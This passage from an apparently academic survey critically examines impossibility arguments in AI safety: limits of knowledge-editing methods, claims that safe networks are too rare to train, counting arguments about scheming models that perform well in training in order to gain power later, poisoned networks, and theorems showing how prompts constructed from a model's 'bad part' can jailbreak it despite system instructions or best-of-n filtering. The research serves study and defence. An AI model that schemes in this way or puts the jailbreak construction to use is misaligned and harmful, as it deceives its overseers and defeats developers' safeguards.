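where c is a constant that describes how much the features' directions overlap. The argument is that perfect locality imposes n − 1 conditions on the edit, but only d − 1 degrees of freedom remain to satisfy them.

In this theorem, "generalisation" requires only that the edit work for one exact key, not for paraphrases of the question. The proof also has a gap, because Guo assumes that no two features overlap by more than c/√d, but a lower limit on the damage requires a minimum overlap.

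A weaker limit holds without any assumption about angles. The least-squares calculation behind ROME shows that any linear edit that changes one key's value exactly must also disturb the values of other keys. The squared disturbances, measured relative to the square of the intended change, add up to at least 1/h − 1, where h = kᵀC⁻¹k. Across all features, h averages at most 1/α, so the mean squared disturbance, averaged over edits and features, is at least (α − 1)/(n − 1). With 4,096 dimensions and Guo's estimate of α = 2.1 for Llama-2 7B, the root-mean-square disturbance is at least 1.1% of the intended change, close to the figure for random directions. Linear edits must therefore disturb other features if there are more features than dimensions, although most of the disturbance may fall on a few related facts.

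Guo goes on to derive a budget for the number of edits:

K* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α)),

where η is the average size of an edit and τ is the largest acceptable disturbance. For Llama-2 7B this gives about 13. The formula adds up the disturbances as if they all pointed the same way, but the proof describes the edits as independent. The variance given in the proof would allow about 85 edits, and the budget would then grow with d instead of √d.

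The thesis compares the budget with experiments on Llama-2 7B. The table shows the share of 5,000 general-knowledge facts that the model retained. MEMIT extends ROME by spreading each edit over several layers, three in these experiments.

| Number of edits | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained with ROME | 99.1% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 84.1% | 74.3% | 58.1% |
| Retained with MEMIT | 99.4% | 97.8% | 94.7% | 90.4% | 83.7% | 72.9% |

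With ROME, retention fell below 90% between 10 and 15 edits, matching the predicted budget of 13. But Guo calibrated τ on the same kind of retention test, and values of τ from 0.05 to 0.15 would have given budgets from 6 to 19. With MEMIT, retention fell below 90% between 15 and 25 edits, though the predicted budget was 38. Comparisons between models provide better evidence. For four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 7B, the predicted budgets were 4.7, 6.2, 9.1 and 12.8, and the observed budgets were 5, 6, 9 and 13. This fits growth with √d, though larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways.

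### Whether stored facts behave like random directions

Hu and colleagues measured p for 128 facts in 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that were not, and the distribution had a long tail. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Changing Mayakovsky's native language to French at that layer would therefore change Bukovsky's too. p was also 1.00 for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, although they come from different companies.

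Random directions are therefore a fair approximation for most pairs of facts, but a very poor one for related facts. An edit does most of its damage to related facts, much as erasing a concept from an image generator mostly damages related concepts. In 4,096 dimensions, a single edit with p = 0.95 disturbs another fact as much as about 3,700 independent edits in random directions.

Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. Their measurements support this only in part. The keys looked nearly perpendicular only after whitening, the same rescaling that LEACE uses, and pairs drawn from almost any whitened distribution have small overlaps on average, however the model represents its facts. The long tail of the overlaps is more informative, but superposition need not be its cause. Even in a model with a separate dimension for every feature,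 two Russian writers could share a feature such as "Russian", and an edit that used this feature would affect both.

They also report that larger models have weaker superposition, based on their finding that the kurtosis of p rises with model size. Kurtosis is high when most values lie close together and a few lie far away. It does not depend on the overall size of the overlaps, so a rise in kurtosis is not enough to show that the overlaps shrink.

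### Damage from a single edit

One edit usually does little harm to general knowledge, as the 99% retention in Guo's experiment shows, but occasionally it ruins the model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to change one fact at a time in GPT-J, starting from the original model each time. After they taught it that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, it could no longer write coherent text. The 30 worst-affected edited copies scored close to chance on standard tests. The two other models they tested also collapsed after some edits, but only with facts from one of the two datasets.

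Ordinary checks for side effects can miss such a collapse. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers changed the maker of a program called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edited model passed the locality check but scored 54.6% on a two-choice test of physical common sense.

ROME's formula suggests one way a single edit could cause a collapse that nearly perpendicular directions do not explain. The formula divides by kᵀC⁻¹k, so if that number is very small, the change to the weights is very large and p can be far above 1 for many other keys.

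*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of method on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. GRACE stores edits separately and applies one only when an input is close to a stored key. Sutton and colleagues show that it is a variant of their mechanism. AlphaEdit restricts ROME-style changes to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. SCR leaves the weights unchanged and retrieves the new fact as text. In the table, each cell gives the score after a single edit, then the score after a long sequence of edits.

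| Method | New fact, original question | New fact, paraphrased question | Unrelated questions | Reasoning from the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| GRACE | 31% → 38% | 3% → 3% | 15.5% → 15.5% | 4.0% → 4.0% |
| ROME | 36% → 1% | 42% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 18.0% → 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% → 46% | 24% → 35% | 13.5% → 8% | 8.9% → 7.6% |
| SCR | 85% → 90% | 84% → 90% | 15.5% → 15.5% | 41.9% → 45.3% |

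The original model's baseline score on the unrelated questions is only 15.5%. GRACE left this score unchanged, as the optimistic theory predicts for an edit with a detector. A single ROME edit reduced it to 3%, which is far more damage than in Guo's experiment and more than random directions would cause. For single edits, the optimistic prediction therefore holds if the edit responds only to its own prompt. The pessimists are right that ROME-style edits affect unrelated prompts, but the size of the effect varies far more than their formulas suggest.

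### Damage from many edits

Most editing methods severely damaged models when used for long sequences of edits. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, ROME and several others reduced scores to almost zero on every measure. Ten edits with ROME lowered average accuracy on mathematical problems by only 2.7 percentage points, but 100 edits lowered it to nearly zero. When Yang and colleagues applied, one after another, the edits that had caused trouble individually, the model collapsed within dozens of edits for nearly every combination of method and model.

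AlphaEdit preserved performance better. After 100 edits, the reasoning model still solved mathematical problems about as well as before. The method removes most of the part of an edit that would act on existing keys. Guo's argument implies that if keys filled every direction evenly, there would be no unused directions for the edit. Real keys are more uneven. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* that in one layer of Llama 3 8B, the largest 1% of singular values, which measure how strongly the keys extend in each direction, made up over 23% of the sum of all singular values. The premise that keys are evenly spread is therefore only partly true, and an editing method can exploit the unevenness.

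However, the unused directions are not completely empty. Liu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one at a time, and the method's scores all fell to zero. They then blocked every change along the directions in which keys vary most. With this protection, AlphaEdit still worked after all 10,000 edits, and the model gave the new answer for 77.8% of them. For a model of this width, Guo's formula gives a limit of about 64 single-fact edits across the five layers they changed.

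The edits still damaged other knowledge. GPT-J answered 14.3% of unrelated questions correctly before the edits, but only 3.6% after 10,000 edits with AlphaEdit and 4.2% with the added protection. The pessimistic prediction was therefore right that damage accumulates under these methods, but its limit of a dozen or so edits depended on the method.

Editing many facts in one update also helps, because the method can balance the edits' effects on each other. When Liu and colleagues made the 10,000 edits in batches of 200, AlphaEdit and most other methods no longer collapsed on Llama 3 8B.

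### Why some edits are harder than others

Liu and colleagues also explain why one setting does not suit every fact. Methods such as MEMIT use a number μ to control how strongly they protect existing knowledge. For a key k, the paper defines editability as

E = kᵀC⁻¹k / μ,

with slightly different versions for different methods. E is large if the key points in directions that existing knowledge seldom uses. They prove that a single edit achieves a fraction E/(1 + E) of the intended change. An edit with E = 1 gets halfway, and one with E = 9 gets 90% of the way.

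In 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, those with low editability tended to fail but did little damage, while those with high editability usually succeeded but disturbed unrelated answers more. With a fixed μ, low-editability edits do little damage partly because the method barely carries them out. This helps explain why high-editability edits did more damage, even though a key in a seldom-used direction should conflict with fewer facts.

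The researchers therefore choose μ separately for each edit to keep E constant. This prevented EMMET and HSE, another ROME-style method, from collapsing during 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, but only delayed AlphaEdit's collapse from about 2,000 edits to 5,000. The theorem covers one edit at a time and gives no guarantee for a batch whose edits conflict.

### Dimensional collapse as an explanation

Ren and colleagues blame the damage on dimensional collapse, by which they mean that a model's internal representations vary very little in some directions. They measure the effect of an edit in each direction relative to the normal variation there:

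R = √m·|change| / σ,

where m is the number of inputs in the sample and σ is the singular value for that direction. A change of a given size therefore looks larger where σ is small. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest σ was about 40 million times the smallest, and a single edit often exceeded the normal variation in many directions.

This makes the low-variance directions fragile in a relative sense, but it does not show that the model relies on them. A negligible signal may still be negligible after being multiplied by a hundred. Most layers were also not severely collapsed. Their effective rank, a measure of how many directions the representations use, was about 75–80% of 4,096. If the calculation for random directions used 3,249 dimensions instead of 4,096, the typical disturbance from one edit would rise only from 1.6% to 1.8%.

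Ren and colleagues tested whether larger values of R went with worse performance during sequences of edits. For ROME they did on all four performance measures, with rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.91. For AlphaEdit none of the correlations was statistically significant. The ROME correlations could arise simply because distortion and damage both increase as edits accumulate. The researchers call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis. An experiment that added distortion only in low-variance directions and then measured performance would test it more directly.

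### Edits that must generalise

A useful correction should work however the question is phrased. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, GRACE left unrelated answers unchanged, but only 3% of paraphrased questions received the new answer, the same as before the edit. A less strict detector would respond to more paraphrases, but it could also respond to questions about neighbouring facts. If the model represents a question about Mayakovsky and one about Bukovsky more similarly than two phrasings of the Mayakovsky question, no threshold can include the second phrasing and exclude the Bukovsky question.

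ROME-style edits carry over to more paraphrases, but also to questions that should have a different answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods with negated prompts. One edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model then completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it often gives "English" when the prompt ends in "is not" as well.

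They made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct from each of four datasets. The results for AlphaEdit were:

| Dataset | New answer to the normal prompt | Same answer to the negated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MCF | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% |
| WCF | 65.4% | 4.2% |

The other eight methods showed the same pattern, including the exception for WCF. Negating the statement used for the edit also made little difference. After AlphaEdit edited the model with statements such as "is *not* English" from MCF, the model still answered "English" to 83.0% of the normal prompts.

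Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that the edits work through shortcuts, much as adversarial examples do, by linking a name to an answer regardless of the rest of the sentence. This is likely because the methods take the key from the last word of the subject, "Darrieux", and these models read from left to right, so the key is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edit therefore writes the same change in both cases, however many dimensions the model has, and only later layers could correct for the negation. Unedited language models can also handle negation badly, so editing may not account for the whole failure.

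After MEMIT had edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model produced the new answer for 93.4% of MCF prompts. But when asked whether the same edited facts were true or false, it answered "true", which was always correct according to the edits, only 37.3% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50%. The old facts probably remained available to the model by another route.

The pessimistic prediction has come closest to the results for edits that must generalise, mainly because similarity inside the model does not match similarity of meaning closely enough, rather than because of superposition. As a result, a detector handles a paraphrase as a different input, and a ROME-style edit handles a negation as the same input. This limit applies to these ways of changing the weights, not to updating a model's answers in general. SCR, which supplied the new fact as text, answered 90% of paraphrased questions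 correctly after the full sequence of updates and left the score on unrelated questions unchanged.

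## Claims that safe systems are too rare to find

Some impossibility arguments apply geometry to the space of all possible AI systems instead of the inputs or memories of one model. Their claim is that safe systems take up so little of this space that training will miss them. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) gives two versions of this argument, one based on the volume of safe systems and one on counting behaviours, and neither uses concentration of measure.

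### Safe policies as a set of measure zero

Yao calls a system's rule for choosing actions its policy. The volume version of the argument has four steps.

1. A network with n weights corresponds to a point in n-dimensional space. The size of a set of networks is its ordinary volume, known as Lebesgue measure.
2. Robustly safe networks have measure zero in this space.
3. Training starts at a random point and follows a smooth path, which will almost surely miss a set that thin.
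4. Training will therefore almost surely never produce a safe network.

Yao calculates that finding the safe set by sampling starting points would take about 2^1,000,000 attempts for a network with a million weights, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (fewer than 2^266).

Even if step 2 were true, rarity would not establish the conclusion. Every single network has measure zero, and so does the finite set of all networks that anyone has ever trained. If training could not reach sets of measure zero, it could not have produced any of these networks.

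Yao's step 3 relies on the fact that a typical curve misses any set with at least two fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. A fly crossing a room will almost certainly miss a given thread, but it may have to pass through a flat sheet hung across the room, even though the sheet has no volume either. Measure zero is therefore not enough, so Yao adds an axiom that the safe set has fewer than n − 1 dimensions. Another axiom states that almost every training path that starts outside the safe set stays outside it, which is very close to the argument's conclusion.

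The training algorithm also steers training paths, so they are not typical curves. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, gradient descent moves toward the lowest point from any starting position, even though that point has no volume. A smooth path may never reach the point exactly, but it gets arbitrarily close.

The proof of step 2 fails as well. Yao counts a network as robustly safe if every input is at least a distance ε from the decision boundary, where the network's action changes. Yao notes that this margin varies continuously with the weights, then argues that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can always push it below ε. But if a network's margin is 2ε, continuity means that all sufficiently small changes leave it above ε. The safe set therefore contains a small ball around that network, so it has nonzero volume.

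A network with a single ReLU unit is a counterexample to the theorem. It computes

a·max(0, wx + b) + c,

and suppose that it acts unsafely only when this output is negative. If a and c are both positive, that never happens, whatever the input x. When the weights are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero, a quarter of all such networks are safe on every input. They have no decision boundary for a perturbation to cross.

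### Allowing some errors

Yao also argues that the safe set still has measure zero if safety allows an error rate of up to ε. The proof starts from a stricter tolerance δ, for which the safe set supposedly has measure zero, and treats the networks that meet ε as a subset of those that meet δ. This is backwards, because every network with an error rate below 1% also has one below 2%, but not vice versa. The set for ε can therefore have positive measure even if the set for δ has measure zero.

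Yao's own assumptions imply that the safe set has positive volume if even one network has an error rate strictly below ε. Yao assumes that the error rate varies continuously with the weights, so all networks close enough to that one also have error rates below ε.

A simulation in the paper illustrates this. Yao drew 50,000 linear policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. The paper presents this result as support for the measure-zero theorem, but at that rate, finding an acceptable policy by random selection, without any training, would take about 270 attempts on average.

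Yao expects society to demand much more of powerful systems, perhaps an error rate of one in a billion. At that rate, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would still fail about once every 11.6 days. Such a strict standard could make the safe set extremely small, but that alone would not prevent training from reaching it.

### Counting behaviours instead of weights

The other version counts functions. If an input consists of m bits, there are 2^m possible inputs and 2^(2^m) ways to assign one of two actions to each. Yao supposes that exactly one of these functions is perfectly safe. Its share of the total is 2^(−2^m), or about 1 in 10^308 for ten bits. (The proof introduces m as the number of possible inputs, in which case the share is only 2^(−m), or 1 in 1,024 for ten inputs. The doubly exponential figure is correct if m is the number of bits.)

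Tolerating mistakes helps much less here than it does with volume. Allowing them on ten of the 1,024 possible inputs raises the share of safe functions only to about 1 in 10^285. This version of the argument is weak because it counts every function equally, while neither random weights nor training produces all functions equally often. Yao's example of the safe function outputs 0 for every input, and few functions are simpler. If 0 stands for the safe action, a quarter of the single-unit networks above compute that function.

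Those networks are too small to compute most functions, but larger ones show a similar bias toward simple functions. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) cites Teney and colleagues (2024), who found that networks with random weights represent very simple functions.

### Instability and the Fisher information matrix

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, argues that any network capable of useful work must be prone to catastrophic failures. Part of the argument uses the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how sensitive a network's output is to its weights. When the weights change by a small amount Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Each eigenvalue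 of F gives the sensitivity in one direction of weight space.

The argument starts from the observation that in trained networks the largest eigenvalue is typically a million to a hundred million times the smallest. Yao attributes this to the complexity of real tasks, which makes some weights very sensitive and others redundant. Yao then claims that the large eigenvalues guarantee extreme sensitivity and the small ones create instability, so tiny changes to weights or inputs can cause massive changes in behaviour.

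This does not follow, because a ratio does not determine how large the eigenvalues are. If every eigenvalue shrank by a factor of a million, the ratio would stay the same but the network would be far less sensitive. A small eigenvalue indicates stability, because changing the weights in that direction hardly affects the output. In a digit-reading network, Scherlis and Belrose found weights attached to pixels that were never used in their test images. Changing those weights does not affect the network's output on those images, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the ratio is infinite even though nothing is wrong with the network.

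F also describes changes to the weights, whereas a user of a finished model changes only the inputs. For example, a model might estimate a probability from two similar distances, one recorded in metres and the other in kilometres. The difference in units alone makes one eigenvalue of F at least about a million times the other. This is true even if both of the model's weights are zero, in which case it answers 50% to every input and changing the inputs has no effect.

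The paper also calculates the maximum complexity of a safe network. For two-dimensional inputs, the limit is about 0.00003 neurons or parameters, so even a single neuron would be unsafe. The calculation treats every place where a ReLU network switches from one linear piece to another as a potential catastrophe, but only the slope of the output changes abruptly there, not the output itself. Yao concedes that training favours locally stable regions of weight space, which undermines any inference from most possible networks to trained ones.

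### The counting argument for scheming

A more careful argument from rarity concerns goals. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. It contrasts schemers with models that pursue the goal that training rewards, models that pursue reward itself, and models with some other goal that happens to earn reward without any such strategy.

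Models of these other kinds need fairly specific goals to score well. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still score well, because doing well in training would help it survive to pursue that goal afterwards. In this sense, there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers. The argument's conclusion is that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

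Carlsmith thinks some version of this argument underlies most of the case for expecting schemers, but prefers a looser version. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so without a reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith admits this is not especially principled. The report also assumes that the models make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals, an assumption Carlsmith does not consider innocuous.

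### The same count predicts that networks never generalise

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would imply that training almost always produces a network that fails on new data, which is known to be false. A network that generalises has to give specific answers to new inputs, while one that only memorises its training data can give any answers, so there are far more ways to memorise than to generalise.

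One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all 992. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets more than half of all possible problems right. Networks trained on the 992 problems still generalise to new ones. Wider networks usually generalise better, even though they can represent more of the functions that fit the training data but fail on new problems.

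Neural networks generalise well even though they can also represent solutions that generalise badly. Huang and colleagues (2020) trained networks while rewarding them for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks had nearly perfect accuracy on their training data but did little better than chance on new data in a two-way classification task. Many were close in weight space to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new data.

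Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how the possibilities are described. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are random, 1/2 if its midpoint is a random point on a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point within the circle. Similarly, the share of systems with safe goals has no definite value until someone specifies how training selects them.

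### What the count should cover

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay that their parody counts functions when it should count the programs or weight settings that implement them. A simple function has many implementations, because whatever the function does not need can vary freely. A program that draws a straight line through some data, for example, has more room for irrelevant code than one that stores every data point separately. By this count, simple solutions that generalise outnumber memorised ones.

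This reply defends the counting argument against the parody, but it also changes the argument. The argument now depends on how much of the space of programs or weights all schemers together occupy compared with all honest models, not simply on how many goals a schemer could have. Hubinger acknowledges that there is no airtight proof that deception is likely in neural networks and that the assumptions could be wrong.

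Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that counting and simplicity are equivalent. He reasoned that a program that leaves its goal to chance is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and can still do well in training if it is capable enough to scheme. Byrnes also noted that deception takes more computation than honesty, which makes schemers less likely if training favours fast programs. In a separate analysis of simplicity arguments, Carlsmith notes that they are often vague about what "simple" means and how training would select for it.

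Belrose and Pope think that what is known about training is evidence against scheming. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it detects a chance to succeed. They also doubt that a network has a goal separate from its learned habits, in which case there may be no distinct set of goals to count. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at 0.1% or less. The parody cannot support so low a figure, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming. The figure depends on their claims about what training favours, which they set out only briefly.

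### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose tried to measure the relevant volume directly, as the probability that randomly setting a network's weights, as is done before training, would produce a network that behaves like a given trained one. They counted two networks as similar if the KL divergence between their outputs, averaged over a set of test inputs, was below 0.01 nats (about 0.0144 bits).

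Their method starts at the trained network and moves the weights in a random direction until its behaviour has changed by more than this limit. If r(u) is the distance travelled in direction u and n is the number of weights, the volume of the surrounding region is

V = (S/n)·E[r(u)ⁿ],

where S is the surface area of the unit sphere in n dimensions and E is the average over all directions. (The version that uses the initial weight distribution replaces r(u)ⁿ with an integral along each direction.)

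Raising the distance to the power n makes the average hard to estimate. With a million weights, a direction in which the distance is 1% longer contributes about 10^4,321 times as much. A random sample will almost always miss the directions that contribute most, so the estimate is usually far too low. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sampled more often from directions in which behaviour changes slowly, using information that a common training algorithm already collects. They corrected for the uneven sampling, so a large overestimate remained very unlikely and the higher of two estimates was almost certainly better.

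The estimated probability for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, is 1 in 10^360,000,000. The true probability may be much higher, because the method still tends to underestimate. But if the estimate is even roughly right, ordinary training found a working language model even though such models are far rarer than the one-in-2^1,000,000 target that Yao considered physically impossible to find.

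### Whether training favours larger regions

Comparing volumes could still be informative if the volume hypothesis holds, meaning that training tends to end up in the larger of two regions that fit the data equally well. Chiang and colleagues (2022) tested this by drawing random weights until a network fitted the training data. On very simple tasks, networks found this way generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues (2021) found evidence that, among functions that fit the data, gradient descent selects each one roughly in proportion to how often random weights produce it.

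If that is right, random weights already tend to produce simple functions, and training mostly has to find weights that fit the data. A correct count would then predict the good generalisation that Belrose and Pope point to.

Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one, each with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network had the smaller volume by the end of training, as the hypothesis predicts for a network that generalises badly. It had the larger volume until about step 30,000, when its results on new images also began to diverge from its results on the poison set.

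Support for the hypothesis is limited. Scherlis and Belrose think its strongest version, in which training finds a network with probability exactly proportional to its volume and fit, is probably false for real networks. Random search is feasible only for very easy tasks, and nobody knows how close the volume estimates are to the true values. A difference in volume between two trained networks also does not show that volume determined which one training found.

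### Capability and goals

These studies explain how training can find extremely rare networks that perform well on new data similar to their training data. They do not show which goal such a network has, because several goals can lead to the same performance.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), raised in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, shows the difference. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video game level. The agent learned to go right instead. That rule was simple and fitted the training data perfectly, so a preference for simple functions did not protect against it. But moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels corrected the behaviour, although countless other rules would have fitted those levels too.

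The correction worked because moving right no longer earned the reward. Extra examples may not help in the same way with a schemer. As Byrnes points out, a sufficiently capable schemer would give the correct answers in training whatever its goal was, so every goal remains compatible with the data. The coin-collecting agent was far too simple to reason about its own training, so its behaviour is weak evidence about models that can do so.

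Volume estimates might eventually help distinguish such cases. Scherlis and Belrose could tell the poisoned classifier from the ordinary one using only training images on which the two behaved indistinguishably, and they hope similar methods will one day detect scheming. The poisoned network had to learn extra behaviour to fail on particular images, which may be why it took up less volume. A schemer might also need extra mechanisms, or it might use the same planning abilities as an honest model to pursue a different goal. The experiments did not compare models with different goals, so they do not show whether schemers occupy more or less of weight space than honest models that perform equally well.

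## Claims that any imperfect language model can be made to misbehave

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Some researchers argue that no training can rule out jailbreaks, because if a model keeps any tendency to behave badly, some input will bring it out. This argument resembles the theorems about classifiers, but what should count as the bad set and how to measure distance are less clear for a language model than for an image classifier.

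### A model as a mixture of behaviours

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) uses an approach called behaviour expectation bounds. It assumes that every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour expectation is the average score of the sentences it writes, and this average can change with the prompt.

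They then split the model's distribution over texts, P, into two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone enters a prompt. For instance, if some of the training text came from abusive websites, P₋ could stand for text in their style. Safety training is meant to make α small.

A prompt changes the weights because it is evidence about which part the text comes from. By Bayes' rule, a prompt s multiplies the odds that the text comes from the bad part by P₋(s)/P₊(s). Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of this ratio, on average, by more than some β > 0. The theorem follows in four steps.

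1. For texts of n sentences drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio averages more than nβ.
2. At least one such text must reach nβ, since the values cannot all be below their average.
3. With this text as the prompt, the odds of the bad part are at least α·exp(nβ).
4. Once these odds are high, the model behaves almost exactly as P₋ would.

Let γ be the highest score, on average, that P₋ has after any prompt. The theorem states that a prompt of

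(1/β)·(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences can bring the model's expected score below γ + ε.

Suppose α is one in a million and β is 5. One sentence can raise the weight of the bad part to 0.015%, two to 2.2%, three to 77% and four to 99.8%. Making the bad part another million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences to the required length. With ε = 0.01, the guarantee would apply to a service that limited prompts to ten sentences unless α were below about one in 10¹⁹.

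The proof does not use concentration of measure, an expanding set, or the number of dimensions. The prompt can be short because each sentence multiplies the odds.

### What the mixture theorem assumes

Wolf and colleagues summarise their result as covering any behaviour that has a finite probability, within the limits of their framework. Those limits matter because they exclude some models, such as one that writes a bad sentence one time in a million, at random, whatever came before. Bad behaviour always remains possible, but no prompt makes it more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because no part of it has a fixed positive weight and keeps behaving badly.

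Real language models are useful largely because they adapt to their context, which also makes them more vulnerable than this imaginary one. But the theorem requires P₋ to behave badly after every possible prompt, and even a very abusive website contains some polite replies. The proof uses this assumption only for the prompts it constructs, so a weaker one might be enough.

This persistent bad part replaces the spread premise and is the weakest point of the argument. The size premise is easy to meet, since any positive α will do, and a few sentences is a short distance. Whether the demand premise holds depends on the behaviour, because one rude sentence rarely matters but one set of working instructions for a weapon might.

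The researchers tested their account on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023. Because P₋ can't be extracted from a real model, they approximated it with a model trained to show the negative side of agreeableness. As prompts from this substitute grew longer, the chat model's behaviour approached the substitute's. This took about three sentences, as the fitted formula predicted.

The measured values are less consistent than this match suggests. Comparing the substitute with the original chat model gave a β of about 20. Wolf and colleagues put log(1/α) between 18 and 30, so α is between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. With log(1/α) in that range, a required length of three sentences implies a β of at most 10. The experiment therefore supports the general pattern but determines the parameters only roughly. It also tested only two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration,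 and so provides little evidence about requests that developers guard against more closely.

For a model without safety training, the estimate of β was a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. If so, training could make a model behave better in ordinary use but easier to jailbreak. For example, if training reduced α from one in a thousand to one in a billion while raising β from 1 to 5, the prompt length needed to make the two parts equally likely would fall from about seven sentences to four.

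The theorem's proof shows not only that the prompt exists but also how to construct it. The construction requires a good approximation of P₋, which the researchers could train because the weights of Llama 2 are public. The theorem gives no estimate of how much work an attacker would need to do without such an approximation.

### Instructions, conversations and selection

Developers often place fixed instructions before the user's text. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under stronger assumptions, a long enough prompt can overcome these instructions, and that the length guaranteed to suffice grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. In their experiment, the default instructions delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good part, so the user needs more text in total.

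Another theorem covers a system that generates several answers and shows only the best. For n answers, the guaranteed prompt length rises by log(n)/β sentences. With β = 5, choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds only 1.4 sentences.

The theorem does not cover safeguards outside the model that can withhold every answer, because its system has to show one even if all of them are bad. The theorem assumes that the system knows each answer's true score, so if it were allowed to show nothing, it could block every answer with a negative score and would never misbehave. A real filter makes mistakes, and an attacker may find an input that gets past both the model and the filter. Proving that such an input exists would require showing that the combined system also has a persistent bad part. Wolf and colleagues limit their theorems to models with fixed weights that only text can influence, and they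 recommend methods that control a model while it is running.

### Harmful answers as a region of a simplex

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) stay closer to the geometry of the classifier theorems in *Mission Impossible*. They modelled their proof on Shafahi and colleagues' proof, but applied it to a model's outputs instead of its inputs.

Suppose a harmful request has n possible answers, of which n₀ are harmful. The model gives each answer a probability, and because these probabilities add up to 1, they correspond to a point in a shape called the probability simplex, which is a triangle when n is 3. The harmful zone contains every point at which the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. When that total is exactly p, someone who repeats the request needs about 1/p attempts on average to get a harmful answer.

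The harmful zone's share of the simplex's volume is

Σ C(n−1, j)·pʲ·(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to n₀ − 1,

where C(n−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n − 1. This is also the probability of getting fewer than n₀ heads in n − 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

Take 11 possible answers, two of them harmful, and p = 0.1. The sum has two terms:

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.349 + 0.387 = 0.736.

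The harmful zone fills 74% of the simplex, although fewer than a fifth of the answers are harmful.

Now suppose that an attacker can reword the request and thereby change the probabilities by a total of ε, adding up the increases and decreases. At most half of this change can go towards harmful answers, so expanding the harmful zone by ε lowers its threshold from p to p − ε/2. With ε = 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.05 and the sum becomes

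0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.599 + 0.315 = 0.914.

The expanded zone fills 91% of the simplex. (The published theorem replaces the sum with a normal approximation, which suits only large n. For the 74% in this example, it would give 50%.)

When there are many possible answers, the volume of the harmful zone changes abruptly as the share of answers that are harmful passes p. If n is 1,001 and p is still 0.1, the zone fills less than one part in 100 million of the simplex when 50 answers are harmful, and almost all of it when 200 are. This happens because of concentration of measure. At almost every point of a high-dimensional simplex, the total probability of the harmful answers is close to their share of the list.

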